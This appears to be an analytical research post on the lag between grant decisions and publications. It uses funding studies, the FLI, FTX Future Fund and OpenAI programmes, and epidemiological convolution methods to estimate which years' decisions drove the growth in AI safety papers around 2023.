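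Acknowledgement lag is the time between a grant's award and a publication that names the grant as support. The term comes from *Acknowledgement Lag and Impact* (Ihli, 2016), a master's thesis on the US National Science Foundation, which funds most sciences except medicine. Ihli searched for journal articles published from 2010 to 2014 that named foundation grants awarded from 1979 to 2014, and found 64,178 pairs of an article and a grant. The most common lag was three years. About 63% of the pairs had a lag of four years or less, and 17% had a lag of seven years or more.

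| Field | Median lag in years | Two years or less | Seven years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 3 | 41% | 7% |
| Mathematics | 3 | 28% | 8% |
| Computer science | 4 | 27% | 14% |
| Engineering | 4 | 27% | 15% |
| Plant and animal science | 6 | 12% | 40% |

Four years is probably too long for AI safety, although computer science is the closest field in the table. Ihli also wanted to compare the journals' standing, so the data exclude conference papers, which have no journal ranking. Riley pointed out in a later article that computer scientists value conference papers more than journal articles. Preprints and forum posts come out even sooner.

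The figures are also coarse, because Ihli subtracted the grant's calendar year from the article's. A recorded gap of three years could therefore be as short as 25 months (December 2010 to January 2013) or as long as 47 months (January 2010 to December 2013).

Ihli's lags are in effect backward lags, because the articles all come from one five-year period while the awards go back decades. AI safety funding has grown very quickly, so the same method would probably find shorter lags in that field even if the research took just as long.

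Lags are longer when the intended result is a career. *Association of publication record and independent NIH funding* (Michelson, 2022) covers 6,744 researchers who received American career development awards, which help scientists become independent. Of these, 3,943 later won a research grant of their own, after a median of 5.6 years. Funders who pay for people to move into AI safety may have to wait about as long to see who leads a research group, though people might advance faster in a young field with few senior researchers.

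### Papers that name a grant and papers it caused

Scientists can credit a grant that did little to support their paper. Riley and colleagues found that nearly 16,000 of about 456,000 papers came out before the linked project had started, and they left these out of the timings. But they kept papers from the first few months of each project, and much of that work must also have begun before the grant. The average of 15.2 months is therefore probably too short for research that began because of the grant.

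Applicants for NIH's standard research grants need enough preliminary data to show that the project is feasible, so they have often done part of the research before they apply. The same is likely in AI safety when a funder asks for evidence that an idea works. A researcher might pay for the first experiments with savings or an older grant, apply with the results, and thank the new funder in the paper.

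Record-keeping can put even more old papers under a new grant. NIH gives all renewals of a project the same core number and links papers to that number. In its example, a search for papers from four awards made in fiscal years 2015 to 2017 returns 54 papers, 47 of them published before 2015. Riley and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing only new grants. Anyone linking papers to grants for AI safety groups that one funder has supported repeatedly would need to do the same, or work out which grant funded each paper.

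Researchers usually estimate a grant's effect by comparing applicants who got money with similar applicants who didn't. Jacob and Lefgren (2007), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, did this with all applications to NIH from 1980 to 2000 for postdoctoral fellowships and standard research grants. Reviewers score each application, and the chance of getting money falls steeply around a certain score. Applicants just above and just below that score are about equally good, so a difference in what they publish later is probably due to the money.

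The difference between funded and unfunded applicants was about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 20% for postdoctoral fellows and 7% for people with research grants. For research grants, this implies that a typical applicant near the cut-off would publish about 14 papers in five years without the grant and 15 with it. If the researcher named the grant in all 15, counting acknowledgements would attribute 15 papers to the grant when it had added one.

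Jacob and Lefgren suggest that the effect is small partly because rejected applicants find money elsewhere. Research funding as a whole may add more than their estimate implies, because when a rejected applicant wins a grant from a second funder, another applicant may miss out, and the comparison doesn't include that person. The estimate also applies to established scientists with several places to apply. AI safety has had few large funders outside AI companies, so a rejection there could mean more lost papers. But a rejected AI researcher may be able to do similar work in a well-paid industry job.

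*Fate of Protocols Submitted to a French National Funding Scheme* covers clinical research projects submitted in 2000 and reports a median time to publication of 6.3 years. Projects the scheme funded took about as long to publish as the others. The comparison included only 131 projects, so it could have missed a modest difference.

The New Zealand government's Marsden Fund pays for basic research. In *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*, Gush, Jaffe and colleagues (2015) studied 1,263 proposals that reached the fund's second round between 2003 and 2008, of which 41% were funded. They compared the later papers of funded and unfunded teams, adjusting for how much each team had published before and how the fund's panel had ranked its proposal. They counted everything the researchers published, whether or not it related to the proposal, so they didn't have to rely on funding acknowledgements.

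Funded teams published 6–15% more papers. When Gush and colleagues followed individual researchers year by year, those with funding published 3–5% more for five years after the grant. But they found it hard to tell when the extra papers appeared or how long the effect lasted. The average researcher on these teams made six proposals and won 1.2 grants between 2000 and 2012, so a 2009 paper might have resulted from a 2004 grant, a 2007 grant, or neither. The effect is also small enough to be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in output. For somebody who publishes four papers a year, 3–5% is one extra paper every five to eight years.

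The acknowledgement lag can differ from the time a grant takes to have an effect. In a hypothetical case, a researcher publishes a paper every six months with or without a grant, and acknowledges the grant in every paper published after it arrives. The grant also makes one additional project possible, which leads to a paper after three years. The acknowledgement lag is six months, but the grant adds nothing to the literature until the three-year project is published.

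### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

The Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, after which Elon Musk promised it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute asked for proposals almost at once. Kumar (2016), in *Grants Timeline*, gives these dates:

| Event | Date | Days after the call |
|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals | 22 January 2015 | 0 |
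| Short proposals due | 1 March 2015 | 38 |
| Full proposals due | 17 May 2015 | 115 |
| Awards announced | 1 July 2015 | 160 |
| Money paid and projects begin | 1 September 2015 | 222 |
| One-year projects end | 31 August 2016 | 587 |
| Multi-year projects end | 31 August 2018 | 1,317 |

Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that 37 of almost 300 applicant teams had won funding. The winners were to share about $7 million over three years.

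Most of the money came from Musk. The rest came from Open Philanthropy, which had read the proposals and thought too many good ones would go unfunded. It told the institute in about May that it planned to give at least $1 million, and settled on $1,186,000 when the review panel met in late June. The funding decision could therefore be dated to January, when Musk committed money before anyone had written a proposal, or to about five months later, when Open Philanthropy chose its amount after seeing which projects its money would add. The panel had placed about eight of the 37 projects below the funding cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute.

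Open Philanthropy looked at the results a year and a half after the projects began, about 20 months after the awards. By then the institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers, slightly more than one per project, and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. The one-year projects had finished, but the three-year projects were halfway through. The 43 papers are therefore an interim total, and dividing the full $7 million by 43 would not give the cost of a paper.

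Some of those papers might have come out without the funding. Open Philanthropy's staff identified nine promising projects that they thought were unlikely to have happened without it. They thought eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, who were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. They suspected the same of some of the six projects on policy and strategy. These were impressions, since the staff had not studied the projects in depth.

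The staff had also become more worried about proposals that mention AI safety but mainly continue the researchers' existing work. Such projects could make a funder look fast, because researchers can finish and publish work already under way within months of getting a grant, while those who start on an unfamiliar problem need longer. A programme with a short acknowledgement lag may therefore have changed less of what its grantees do.

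Many of the three-year projects had budgets of around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost, so a paper from such a project probably relied on other money too. The payment terms may also have slowed some teams. Musk's gift had to be paid out in equal yearly shares, and the institute issued its multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants. Grantees said this made it harder to plan future work and hiring, and to get their universities to approve those plans.

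If the grants had the same average lag as those in Riley and colleagues' study, the typical project would have published its first paper in December 2016, about 15 months after payment and nearly two years after the call for proposals. The 222 days before any money arrived would make up almost a third of the time from call to paper.

### The FTX Future Fund: fast decisions and unpaid promises

The FTX Future Fund tried to give money away much faster. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When it launched in late February 2022, the fund planned to give at least $100 million and perhaps $1 billion in its first year, according to Fortune (2022). AI was one of several areas of interest.

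*Announcing the Future Fund* set a deadline of 21 March for the FTX Future Fund's open call, which gave applicants three weeks to apply. More than 1,700 did. In its mid-2022 update, the fund reported that it had decided on a large majority of applications within about two weeks. Most applicants therefore had an answer within five weeks of the call's launch, compared with 160 days for the winners of the Future of Life Institute's call.

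But the fund rejected 96% of these applicants, so the two-week figure mostly describes rejections. Many were quick because the projects had little to do with the fund's goals. About 12% of applications, or roughly 200, took longer because they were complex, expensive, close to the deadline or in a field that the staff didn't know well. The fund approved only 69 applications, so the two-week figure would hardly have changed even if most of those had taken much longer. Staff did approve some of the most obvious cases very quickly. A funder that wants to report how soon its grants can lead to research should time successful applications separately.

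The fund's other method was regranting, which Manifund later used for smaller sums. The fund gave more than 100 outside people budgets for recommending grants, and staff checked their recommendations mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. Staff usually approved a grant within 72 hours. In one case they took less than 24 hours, which allowed a law student to turn down a firm's offer and work on biosecurity policy instead.

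Setting up the regranting programme took longer than making any of its grants. Staff designed its core in early January 2022 and launched it fully in early April (FTX Future Fund, *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach*). They spent much of that time reducing the risk of bad grants. Regrantors had a reason to act soon because their budgets would expire after six months (FTX Future Fund, 2022). By mid-June they had made 168 grants worth about $31 million, though more than half of the regrantors had not yet made any. Across all its funding methods, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which 76, worth $20 million, were for AI.

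#### A summer course within months

A regrant of up to $490,000 paid for ML Safety Scholars, an online summer course in machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 students, mostly undergraduates. The organisers announced it on 4 May 2022 in *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program*. They set an application deadline of 31 May, promised decisions by 7 June, and planned to start the course on 20 June, 47 days after the announcement. The regranting pilot began only in late February, so the funding decision came less than four months before the planned start.

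The course could start quickly because it needed little preparation. Much of the teaching material came from existing online university courses, and students worked from home, so the course needed no office. Thomas Woodside, who managed it, noted that the new lectures on AI safety would have come out anyway. The money paid for students' time and for teaching assistants.

The course ran for ten weeks, one more than planned. Woodside (2022) reports in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that 63 students graduated and 41 dropped out, some because they hadn't believed it would take 30–40 hours a week. Most graduates said they wouldn't have done the course without the stipend, which is some evidence that the grant caused them to do it. But 90% already had some contact with AI safety or effective altruism, and 29% had finished a reading group on AI safety or something similar, so some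 might have entered the field by another route.

By the end of August 2022, the grant had given 63 people some training. Half of these graduates were in their first or second year of university that autumn. If a second-year student finished a four-year degree in 2025 and went straight into a doctorate, their first paper might come out in 2027, using the 18 months assumed earlier. Others could publish much sooner through a fellowship or a university lab. An evaluation of the grant would therefore find a lag of four months if it counted graduates, or about five years if it counted papers.

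#### The collapse and the second round of decisions

The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, writing that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some university researchers never received the money they were promised, and others tried to return what they had received before they could be ordered to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's (2023) summary of a Reuters report.

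The fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September, but there seems to be no public total for how much it paid out. Grants paid in instalments were especially at risk. The newsroom ProPublica, which had support from another Bankman-Fried charity, Building a Stronger Future, was still expecting payments in April 2023 and April 2024 when Fortune reported that they were on hold. A database that records commitments would include all of this money. An analyst using it would find too few resulting papers and might conclude that the lag was long, when some of the projects had lost their funding.

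FTX's collapse also slowed Open Philanthropy, the obvious replacement funder. It paused most new funding for work on the long-term future, including AI safety, while it considered how the loss of FTX's money should affect its funding standards. It continued to honour existing commitments and consider urgent requests. It then invited applications from people who had never received some or all of their Future Fund money, and from people who wanted to set aside what they had received so that they could return it.

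One replacement grant gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalise to cases outside their training data. Another $753,162 helped individuals change careers. Adding the Future Fund's awards to Open Philanthropy's counts some projects twice, even though the grantee may have been paid only once.

Replacement grants also have misleading dates. Suppose the Future Fund approved a project in May 2022 but never paid, and Open Philanthropy took it over in February 2023. Open Philanthropy's award date would fall after ChatGPT's release, even though the Future Fund had chosen the project six months before the release. FTX went bankrupt only 19 days before ChatGPT came out, so funders would have received applications from grantees who had lost their Future Fund money in the same months as applications from people inspired by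 ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's own team and its outside grants

OpenAI's Superalignment team released its first paper 162 days after the company announced the team on 5 July 2023, but the research may have started before or after the announcement. The paper would have taken seven months if the experiments started in May, or three if they started in September.

OpenAI announced its Superalignment Fast Grants in mid-December 2023 and had not reviewed any applications by the end of the year. The grants therefore paid for none of the papers published in 2023 and can't explain any of that year's growth.

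Open Philanthropy's 2021 call took nearly six months from announcement to award. If OpenAI's programme took as long and its projects started immediately, a grant with the average lag in Riley and colleagues' data would lead to its first paper in about September 2025. The programme's first paper would almost certainly appear much earlier, because when a funder supports dozens of projects, at least one is usually close to finished when the money arrives. In Riley and colleagues' data, the time to a first paper ranged from one month to more than ten years.

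It is unfair to compare the Superalignment team's 162 days with the averages for NIH grants. The 162 days is the time to the first paper from a whole team, whose members could work on several projects at once and release whichever finished first. The NIH averages cover thousands of grants, including the slow ones.

### Measured and inferred lags

The table lists the main lags, including those for the two preprints from Open Philanthropy's April 2022 awards. The lags start and end at different events, so a shorter lag doesn't always mean a faster programme.

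| Programme or study | From | To | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH grants, Boyack and Jordan | New grant | Publication | 3 years | Measured median |
| NIH grants, Riley and colleagues | Start of project | First linked paper | 15 months | Measured average |
| Computer science grants, Ihli | Year of award | Journal article naming the grant | 4 years | Measured median, in whole years |
| NIH applicants, Jacob and Lefgren | Award | About one extra paper | Within 5 years | Estimated by comparison with unfunded applicants |
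| Marsden Fund, Gush and colleagues | Proposal | Extra papers | Unclear | Size of the effect estimated, timing not established |
| Future of Life Institute | Call | Payment | 222 days | Measured from published dates |
| Future of Life Institute | Payment | 43 papers | Within 18 months | Institute's interim count |
| Future Fund, open call | Application | Decision | About 2 weeks for most | Funder's report, mostly rejections |
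| ML Safety Scholars | Announcement | First day | 47 days | Planned dates |
| ML Safety Scholars | Funding decision | Paper by a second-year student | About 5 years | Inferred |
| Open Philanthropy, April 2022 awards | Award | Two preprints | 18 and 19 months | Measured dates, inferred link to the award |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Announcement | First paper | 162 days | Measured, though work may have begun earlier |
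| OpenAI's Fast Grants | Announcement | First paper from an average grant | About 21 months | Inferred from other programmes |

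## Which years' decisions a year's output reflects

To find out which years' funding decisions produced the papers of 2023, an analyst has to combine the delays at each stage into one overall lag, then work out how much of each past year's funding was still turning into papers in 2023.

### Adding the stages

In the professor's case, payment took two months, hiring seven and research nine, so the preprint appeared 18 months after the decision. If those were the average times across many projects, the average total would also be 18 months, even if projects with slow hiring tended to have slow research too. But the averages have to come from the same kind of project, because adding a nonprofit's payment time to a medical lab's research time wouldn't give a realistic total for either.

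The spread of the total is harder to work out. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, or by its square root, the standard deviation. For two stages:

variance of total = variance of first + variance of second + 2 × covariance

The covariance is zero if the stages are independent, positive if they tend to be slow together, and negative if a slow first stage tends to go with a quick second one.

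Conference deadlines create a negative correlation between how long research takes and how long the finished work waits to be submitted. Suppose four projects start together and take five, six, seven and eight months, and the next deadline falls at the end of month eight. The teams wait three, two, one and zero months, so all four submit on the same day. Research times and waits each have a variance of 1.25. The variance of the total would be 2.5 if they were uncorrelated, but here it is zero. If deadlines are four months apart, a fifth team that needs one day more than the slowest of the four has to wait until the end of month 12.

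Queues usually have the opposite effect and make the total delay more variable. Suppose a funding decision takes two months in quiet times and six in busy times, while hiring takes three months in quiet times and seven in busy times because the same surge of interest overloads employers. If quiet and busy times are equally common, the total delay averages nine months. Its standard deviation would be 2.8 months if the two stages were independent, but it is four months because both are slow at the same time.

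The average and spread of each stage's length are enough to calculate the average of the whole lag but not its spread, which also depends on how the stages' lengths vary together. Epidemiologists have the same problem. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* compares the time between two people's infections with the time between their first symptoms. Both intervals have the same average, but the time between infections usually varies less because a negative covariance reduces its spread.

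### Output as a weighted sum

Suppose every grant leads to one paper, and 10% of the papers come out in the year of the decision, 40% one year later, 30% two years later and 20% three years later. The table shows which years' decisions led to the papers of 2023, for a funder that makes 100 grants every year and for one that doubles its number of grants every year.

| Year of decision | Share published in 2023 | Steady grants | Papers in 2023 | Doubling grants | Papers in 2023 |
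|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20% | 100 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| 2021 | 30% | 100 | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| 2022 | 40% | 100 | 40 | 200 | 80 |
| 2023 | 10% | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Total | | | 100 | | 160 |

Mathematicians call this kind of weighted sum a convolution. If *D* is the number of decisions in a year and *w*₀, *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the shares of output that appear after zero, one, two or more years, then:

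output in 2023 = *w*₀*D*₂₀₂₃ + *w*₁*D*₂₀₂₂ + *w*₂*D*₂₀₂₁ + …

The second funder made 400 grants in 2023, but they account for only 40 of that year's 160 papers. Half of the 160 came from grants made in 2022.

Real funding shows a similar but less regular delay. *Toward the Assessment of Scientific and Public Health Impacts* follows 161 asthma research grants from an American government institute, and the 2,057 papers linked to them, over 30 years. The number of papers per year roughly followed funding, with a visible lag after funding rose sharply. But the number had already begun to grow before that rise, possibly because early studies helped make the case for more money. About a quarter of the lead researchers had no linked papers, while about 7% had grants that led to more than 100, so the sum is more reliable for a large field than for a handful of grants.

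### Why growth makes output look younger

In the table, a quarter of the second funder's 2023 papers come from decisions made that year, compared with a tenth of the first funder's, although the two funders' projects take equally long. Growth has shortened the second funder's backward lag, as in the earlier example of grants that doubled every year.

Park, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Forward-looking serial intervals correctly link epidemic growth to reproduction numbers*, derive the size of this effect by counting the same events from both ends. Applied to grants, the argument starts with papers published at time *t* that have a lag of *a* years. Counting forward, their number is the decisions made at *t* − *a* multiplied by *f*(*a*), the forward share with that lag. Counting backward, it is all the output at *t* multiplied by *b*(*a*), the backward share. Both counts cover the same papers,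 so:

decisions at (*t* − *a*) × *f*(*a*) = output at *t* × *b*(*a*)

If decisions grow at a continuous rate *r*, there were fewer of them *a* years ago by a factor of *e*^(−*ra*). The backward distribution is therefore proportional to:

*f*(*a*)*e*^(−*ra*)

Dividing by the total makes the shares add up to one. With yearly doubling, *r* is 0.69, and the factor is a half for a one-year lag, a quarter for two years and an eighth for three.

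The formula also requires that the average decision leads to the same amount of output every year. *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* explains that this matters for infections because each infected person caught the disease from one person but may pass it to several. Similarly, one grant can lead to many papers, each with its own lag. If grants double in size but each extra dollar buys less research, *r* should be the growth in the research the grants will eventually produce, which is lower than the growth in dollars.

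Ignoring whether a lag is measured forward or backward in time can cause large errors. Using COVID-19 data from China outside Hubei province, Park and colleagues found that an earlier analysis had underestimated, by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6, how many people each case infected. The effect reverses when case numbers fall, because recent cases become scarce and backward lags look too long.

Charniga and colleagues warn that adjusting the same data for both unfinished cases and growth overcorrects, making the estimated average delay too long. The method they recommend for forward lags performs poorly when growth is very fast and delays are long, and AI safety funding has recently had both.

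### The papers of 2023

Nobody has measured the lag distribution for AI safety as a whole, so the following calculations are illustrations. They use a gamma distribution with a shape of 3 and a scale of 0.6 years, which gives few very short lags and a few very long ones. A project would follow this distribution if it went through three independent stages, each taking a random time that averages 0.6 years (about seven months), for an average total of 1.8 years. Under these assumptions, about 23% of the output appears within one year of the decision, 65% within two and 88% within three.

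An average of 1.8 years, or nearly 22 months, is slightly longer than the 18 and 19 months that the two preprints from Open Philanthropy's April 2022 awards took to appear. It is well below the three- and four-year medians for American government grants, but those medians include time in journal review and count later papers from the same grant.

A gamma distribution is convenient because the growth correction leaves its shape unchanged and only shortens it. The average backward lag becomes:

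3 ÷ (1/0.6 + *r*)

If decisions double every year, the average lag behind a given year's output falls from 1.8 years to 1.3, a drop of 29%. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* describes a disease whose intervals have a similarly shaped distribution, and their average falls from 15 days to 12.6, or 16%. The drop is smaller because infections take about 18 days to double, which is longer than the average interval, whereas AI safety decisions that doubled every year would grow about three and a half times within one average lag.

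The next table shows, for four growth rates, which years' decisions led to the papers of 2023. Growth is assumed to be smooth and to have continued for many years.

| Growth in decisions | 2023 | 2022 | 2021 | Earlier | Average backward lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 38% | 33% | 22% | 1.8 years |
| 33% a year | 11% | 45% | 30% | 14% | 1.5 years |
| Doubling every year | 18% | 52% | 24% | 7% | 1.3 years |
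| Tripling every year | 25% | 55% | 17% | 3% | 1.1 years |

The 2023 column is small because a decision made that year had, on average, only six months left to lead to a paper. Even if the number of decisions tripled every year, three quarters of the papers would come from decisions made in earlier years.

### Which growth rate to use

When decisions grow steadily for long enough, output grows at the same rate, so output growth is a rough guide to *r*. ETO's 312% rise in safety papers between 2018 and 2023 is about 33% a year, which is why that rate is in the table. Other measures grew at very different rates. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that technical staff grew by 21% a year. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 dataset of events, grants and papers, interpretability preprints rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, or roughly 80% a year.

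The staff figure is probably too low. The analysis assumes that each organisation has always been its current size. It therefore counts Google DeepMind's 2025 safety staff in every year from 2010, when the company began. This overstates the early field's size and understates its later growth. The author agreed with a reader that the resulting estimate of about 50 people in 2015 was too high.

Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding didn't grow steadily before 2023. *A genealogy of AI safety* puts its yearly total for technical safety at $43.2 million in 2017, most of it a single $30 million grant to OpenAI, and at a peak of $81.7 million in 2021. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates its 2023 total for AI safety at about $46 million. The two sources may define the field differently, but neither suggests that the amount Open Philanthropy committed each year was doubling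 just before 2023.

Suppose Open Philanthropy's 2022 total was halfway between its 2021 and 2023 totals, and every year before 2021 matched 2023. If each dollar eventually bought the same amount of research, 5% of the resulting 2023 papers would come from decisions made in 2023, 37% from 2022, 41% from 2021 and 16% from earlier years. The 2021 share would be the largest because funding peaked that year.

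Grants for AI governance, which covers policy and institutions, came closer to doubling each year. In the same dataset, they totalled $1.5 million in 2020 and $3.6 million the year after. They then nearly tripled to $10.3 million in 2022, and reached $18.4 million a year later. The 2018 figure is $0.4 million, and the 2019 figure is assumed to be $0.8 million. In the weighted sum, 21% of the 2023 output then comes from decisions made that year, 58% from decisions in 2022, 18% from 2021 and 4% from earlier years.

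But that series omits 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Replacing the $0.8 million assumed for 2019 with $55 million raises the share from before 2021 from 4% to 32%. The true share may be even higher, because a five-year grant pays for work later than the assumed lag allows. A single large commitment can therefore affect this share more than the growth rate does.

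Growth is much faster now. Among the funders for which *AI safety funder bulletin* lists figures for both years, the total rises from about $540 million in 2025 to an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, though some money passes through two funders and may be counted twice. Coefficient Giving, which accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, roughly doubled its commitments in 2025 and expects to nearly triple them in 2026. If the 1.8-year average still applied, its 2026 decisions would produce about a quarter of the 2026 output it funds, assuming its yearly commitments before 2024 were the same as in 2024. Faster approvals would raise that share, but research and hiring would still take time.

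### Adding a fast route

OpenAI's Superalignment team released a paper five months after the company announced the team. A second gamma distribution, with the same shape but a scale of 0.2 years, can represent fast routes like this one. Its average lag is 0.6 years, or about seven months, and 88% of the output appears within a year. Suppose this fast route supplies half of the 2023 papers and the original, slower route supplies the rest.

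| Share of 2023 papers from the fast route | Growth in decisions | 2023 | 2022 | 2021 | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8% | 38% | 33% | 22% |
| Half | None | 25% | 45% | 18% | 11% |
| Half | Doubling every year | 36% | 47% | 13% | 3% |
| Two thirds | Doubling every year | 42% | 46% | 9% | 2% |

Adding the fast route raises the share of output from 2023 decisions from 8% to 25%, a larger change than yearly doubling produces on its own. The table includes a two-thirds share for the fast route because growth also shifts the mix of papers toward it. If funders divide their money equally between the two routes and each dollar eventually buys the same number of papers, each route supplies half of the output when decisions are steady. When decisions double every year, the fast route supplies about 66% of the current year's papers, because the slow route's papers come mostly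 from older, smaller budgets.

Companies may have supplied less than half of AI safety funding in 2023. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that four AI companies spent about $32 million a year on safety teams (range $19 million to $54 million). This estimate multiplies the number of safety researchers by their average salary and doubles the result to cover other costs. For 2023, the paper also lists about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. On these figures, companies supplied a little over a quarter of the money.

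This estimate assumes that spending is a fair guide to output, that all company work takes the fast route, and that funding decisions are steady from year to year. Under those assumptions, 18% of the output would reflect decisions made in 2023, 42% decisions made in 2022, 24% decisions made in 2021, and 16% earlier decisions. Across the range for company spending, the 2023 share would be between 14% and 22%.

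Both assumptions are doubtful. Some company projects take years, and some grants pay for research that is almost finished. The spending estimate also leaves out most universities. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that interpretability gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in recorded grants would predict. Companies and universities probably paid for much of that work, and a calculation based only on grants would leave out their decisions.

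### Papers with more than one decision

The calculation so far gives each paper a single decision date, but many papers have several because they are linked to more than one grant. In Ihli's data, 58,495 articles had 66,740 links to National Science Foundation grants, not counting other funders.

Disease researchers face a similar choice when a patient has met several infectious people. According to *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, treating the earliest contact as the source makes the incubation period look too long, and choosing the latest makes it look too short. Using only patients with one possible source also makes it look too short, because people who fall ill quickly have less time to meet a second infectious person. In the paper's example, based on Ebola, this lowers the estimated average from 11.4 days to 8.1.

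A project that runs for four years has more time to attract a second funder than one that takes six months, so papers that name a single grant probably come from unusually short projects. An analyst who studied only those papers would conclude that the funding decisions behind 2023's output were more recent than they were.

Dating each paper by its latest grant can distort the answer even more. Under steady decisions and the slow route, 55% of the 2023 papers began with decisions made in 2021 or earlier. If half of those projects also received a grant in 2022, using the later date would raise 2022's share from 38% to 65%, even though the research was the same. The first grant's date shows when someone first chose to support the project, but the project might have stopped without the second grant.

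### Preprints, proceedings and people

These calculations all count preprints as the output. The next table keeps decisions steady and uses the slow route, but varies the output counted. It assumes that proceedings appear seven months after the preprint, as they did for OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper. The last row counts everyone employed in the field at an average moment in 2023, assuming that people start nine months after the decision that pays for them and stay for four years.

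| Output counted | 2023 | 2022 | 2021 | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints | 8% | 38% | 33% | 22% |
| Conference proceedings | Under 1% | 20% | 40% | 39% |
| People employed | 1% | 18% | 25% | 56% |

For preprints, 55% of 2023's output comes from funding decisions made in 2021 or earlier, compared with 79% for proceedings. If funding doubled every year, the preprint figure would fall to 31%. The choice of what to count can therefore change the estimate for 2023 about as much as the assumed growth in funding. Papers that needed several submissions would reflect even earlier decisions.

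Counting forum posts would make the field look younger, because they come out sooner. A study cited in a comment on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* found fewer than 20 alignment posts and preprints in 2017 and over 400 in 2022. The number of posts grew much faster than the number of preprints.

A count of employees reflects older decisions than a count of papers does, because it includes everyone who joined earlier and hasn't left. Someone hired with a 2019 grant can still be in the 2023 total, while a preprint counts only in the year it comes out. The number of new hires each year would be more comparable to the number of papers. If each person started exactly nine months after a funding decision, and decisions were spread evenly over time, a quarter of the hires who started in 2023 would result from decisions made that year, and the rest from decisions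 made in 2022.

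## Dating the field's growth when output arrives late

If the number of AI safety papers jumps in 2023, something must have changed earlier, but the jump alone doesn't show what changed or when. The delay between decisions and papers also spreads the effect of a change over time. Even if every funder had doubled its grants on the day ChatGPT was released, the number of papers would have climbed gradually for years.

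### What a sudden jump would look like

Engineers use the term "step response" for the path output follows after an input jumps to a new level and stays there. If lags follow the previous section's gamma distribution, with an average of 1.8 years, 5% of the eventual rise appears within six months of the jump, 23% within one year, 65% within two and 88% within three. A year after the jump, the extra papers come only from projects that take less than a year.

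Suppose funders approved enough research for 100 papers a year until 30 November 2022, and enough for 200 a year from then on.

| Year | Preprints | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 | |
| 2023 | 110 | 10% |
| 2024 | 149 | 35% |
| 2025 | 180 | 21% |
| 2026 | 193 | 8% |

Growth is fastest in 2024, so anyone who dated the cause to that year would be more than a year late. The rise in 2023 would also be hard to notice, because ETO's count of safety papers was already growing by about 33% a year on average. If all the projects took the fast route, with an average lag of 0.6 years, there would be 151 preprints in 2023 instead of 110, and growth would be fastest that year.

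### Three accounts of 2023

Three accounts of the field's growth around 2023 are plausible. In the earlier-money account, funders' decisions from 2020 to 2022 led to the growth, which would have happened without ChatGPT. In the reaction account, ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought in new people and money. In the reinforcement account, the releases had a large effect because earlier grants had already paid for organisations and trained people who could respond. The accounts predict different increases in people, money or output following these causes.

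| Stage | Earlier money | Reaction | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Rise through 2021 and 2022 | Jump within weeks of the release | Rise before the release, then faster |
| Grant decisions | Rise in 2021 and 2022 | Rise from about spring 2023 | Rise in both periods, with existing grantees getting much of the new money |
| Job adverts | Rise in 2022 | Rise from early or mid-2023 | Rise in both periods, soonest at funded organisations |
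| Preprints | Rise in 2022 and 2023 | Rise during 2023 from people who already had salaries, and in 2024 and 2025 from new grants | Rise fastest in 2023, mostly from earlier grantees |
| Proceedings | Rise in 2023 and 2024 | Rise mainly from 2024 | Rise in 2023, then faster in 2024 |

If earlier money caused the growth, the rise would reach each stage in order, and nothing would change at the end of November 2022. If the growth was a reaction to events at that time, some preprints could come out before any new grants, because researchers with salaries can change topic without asking a funder.

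### Grants, applications and job adverts

The available assets of Open Philanthropy, the largest private funder, fell by about half during 2022, largely because the price of Meta shares dropped, according to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024). Open Philanthropy lifted its pause on new commitments for catastrophic risks, including AI, early in 2023. But Berger, its chief executive, wrote that the expansion that year was "more about staffing than funding" and that grants in this area hadn't yet increased much.

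Within about a year, Open Philanthropy lost assets, another large funder collapsed and public interest in AI surged. Open Philanthropy's leaders considered all three when they reviewed their priorities, so even they may not know what they would have done if ChatGPT's release had been the only change.

Open Philanthropy was even slower to expand its technical grants. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that it committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024 and calls that rate of spending too slow. The funder had struggled to hire senior staff, and its earlier technical grants had produced disappointing results. In March 2025, over two years after ChatGPT's release, it was seeking applications for at least $40 million more.

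The UK government moved faster, announcing £100 million for its AI taskforce less than five months after ChatGPT's release and six weeks after GPT-4's. The idea that funders were reacting to these releases therefore fits at least one large public funder better than it fits the largest private one.

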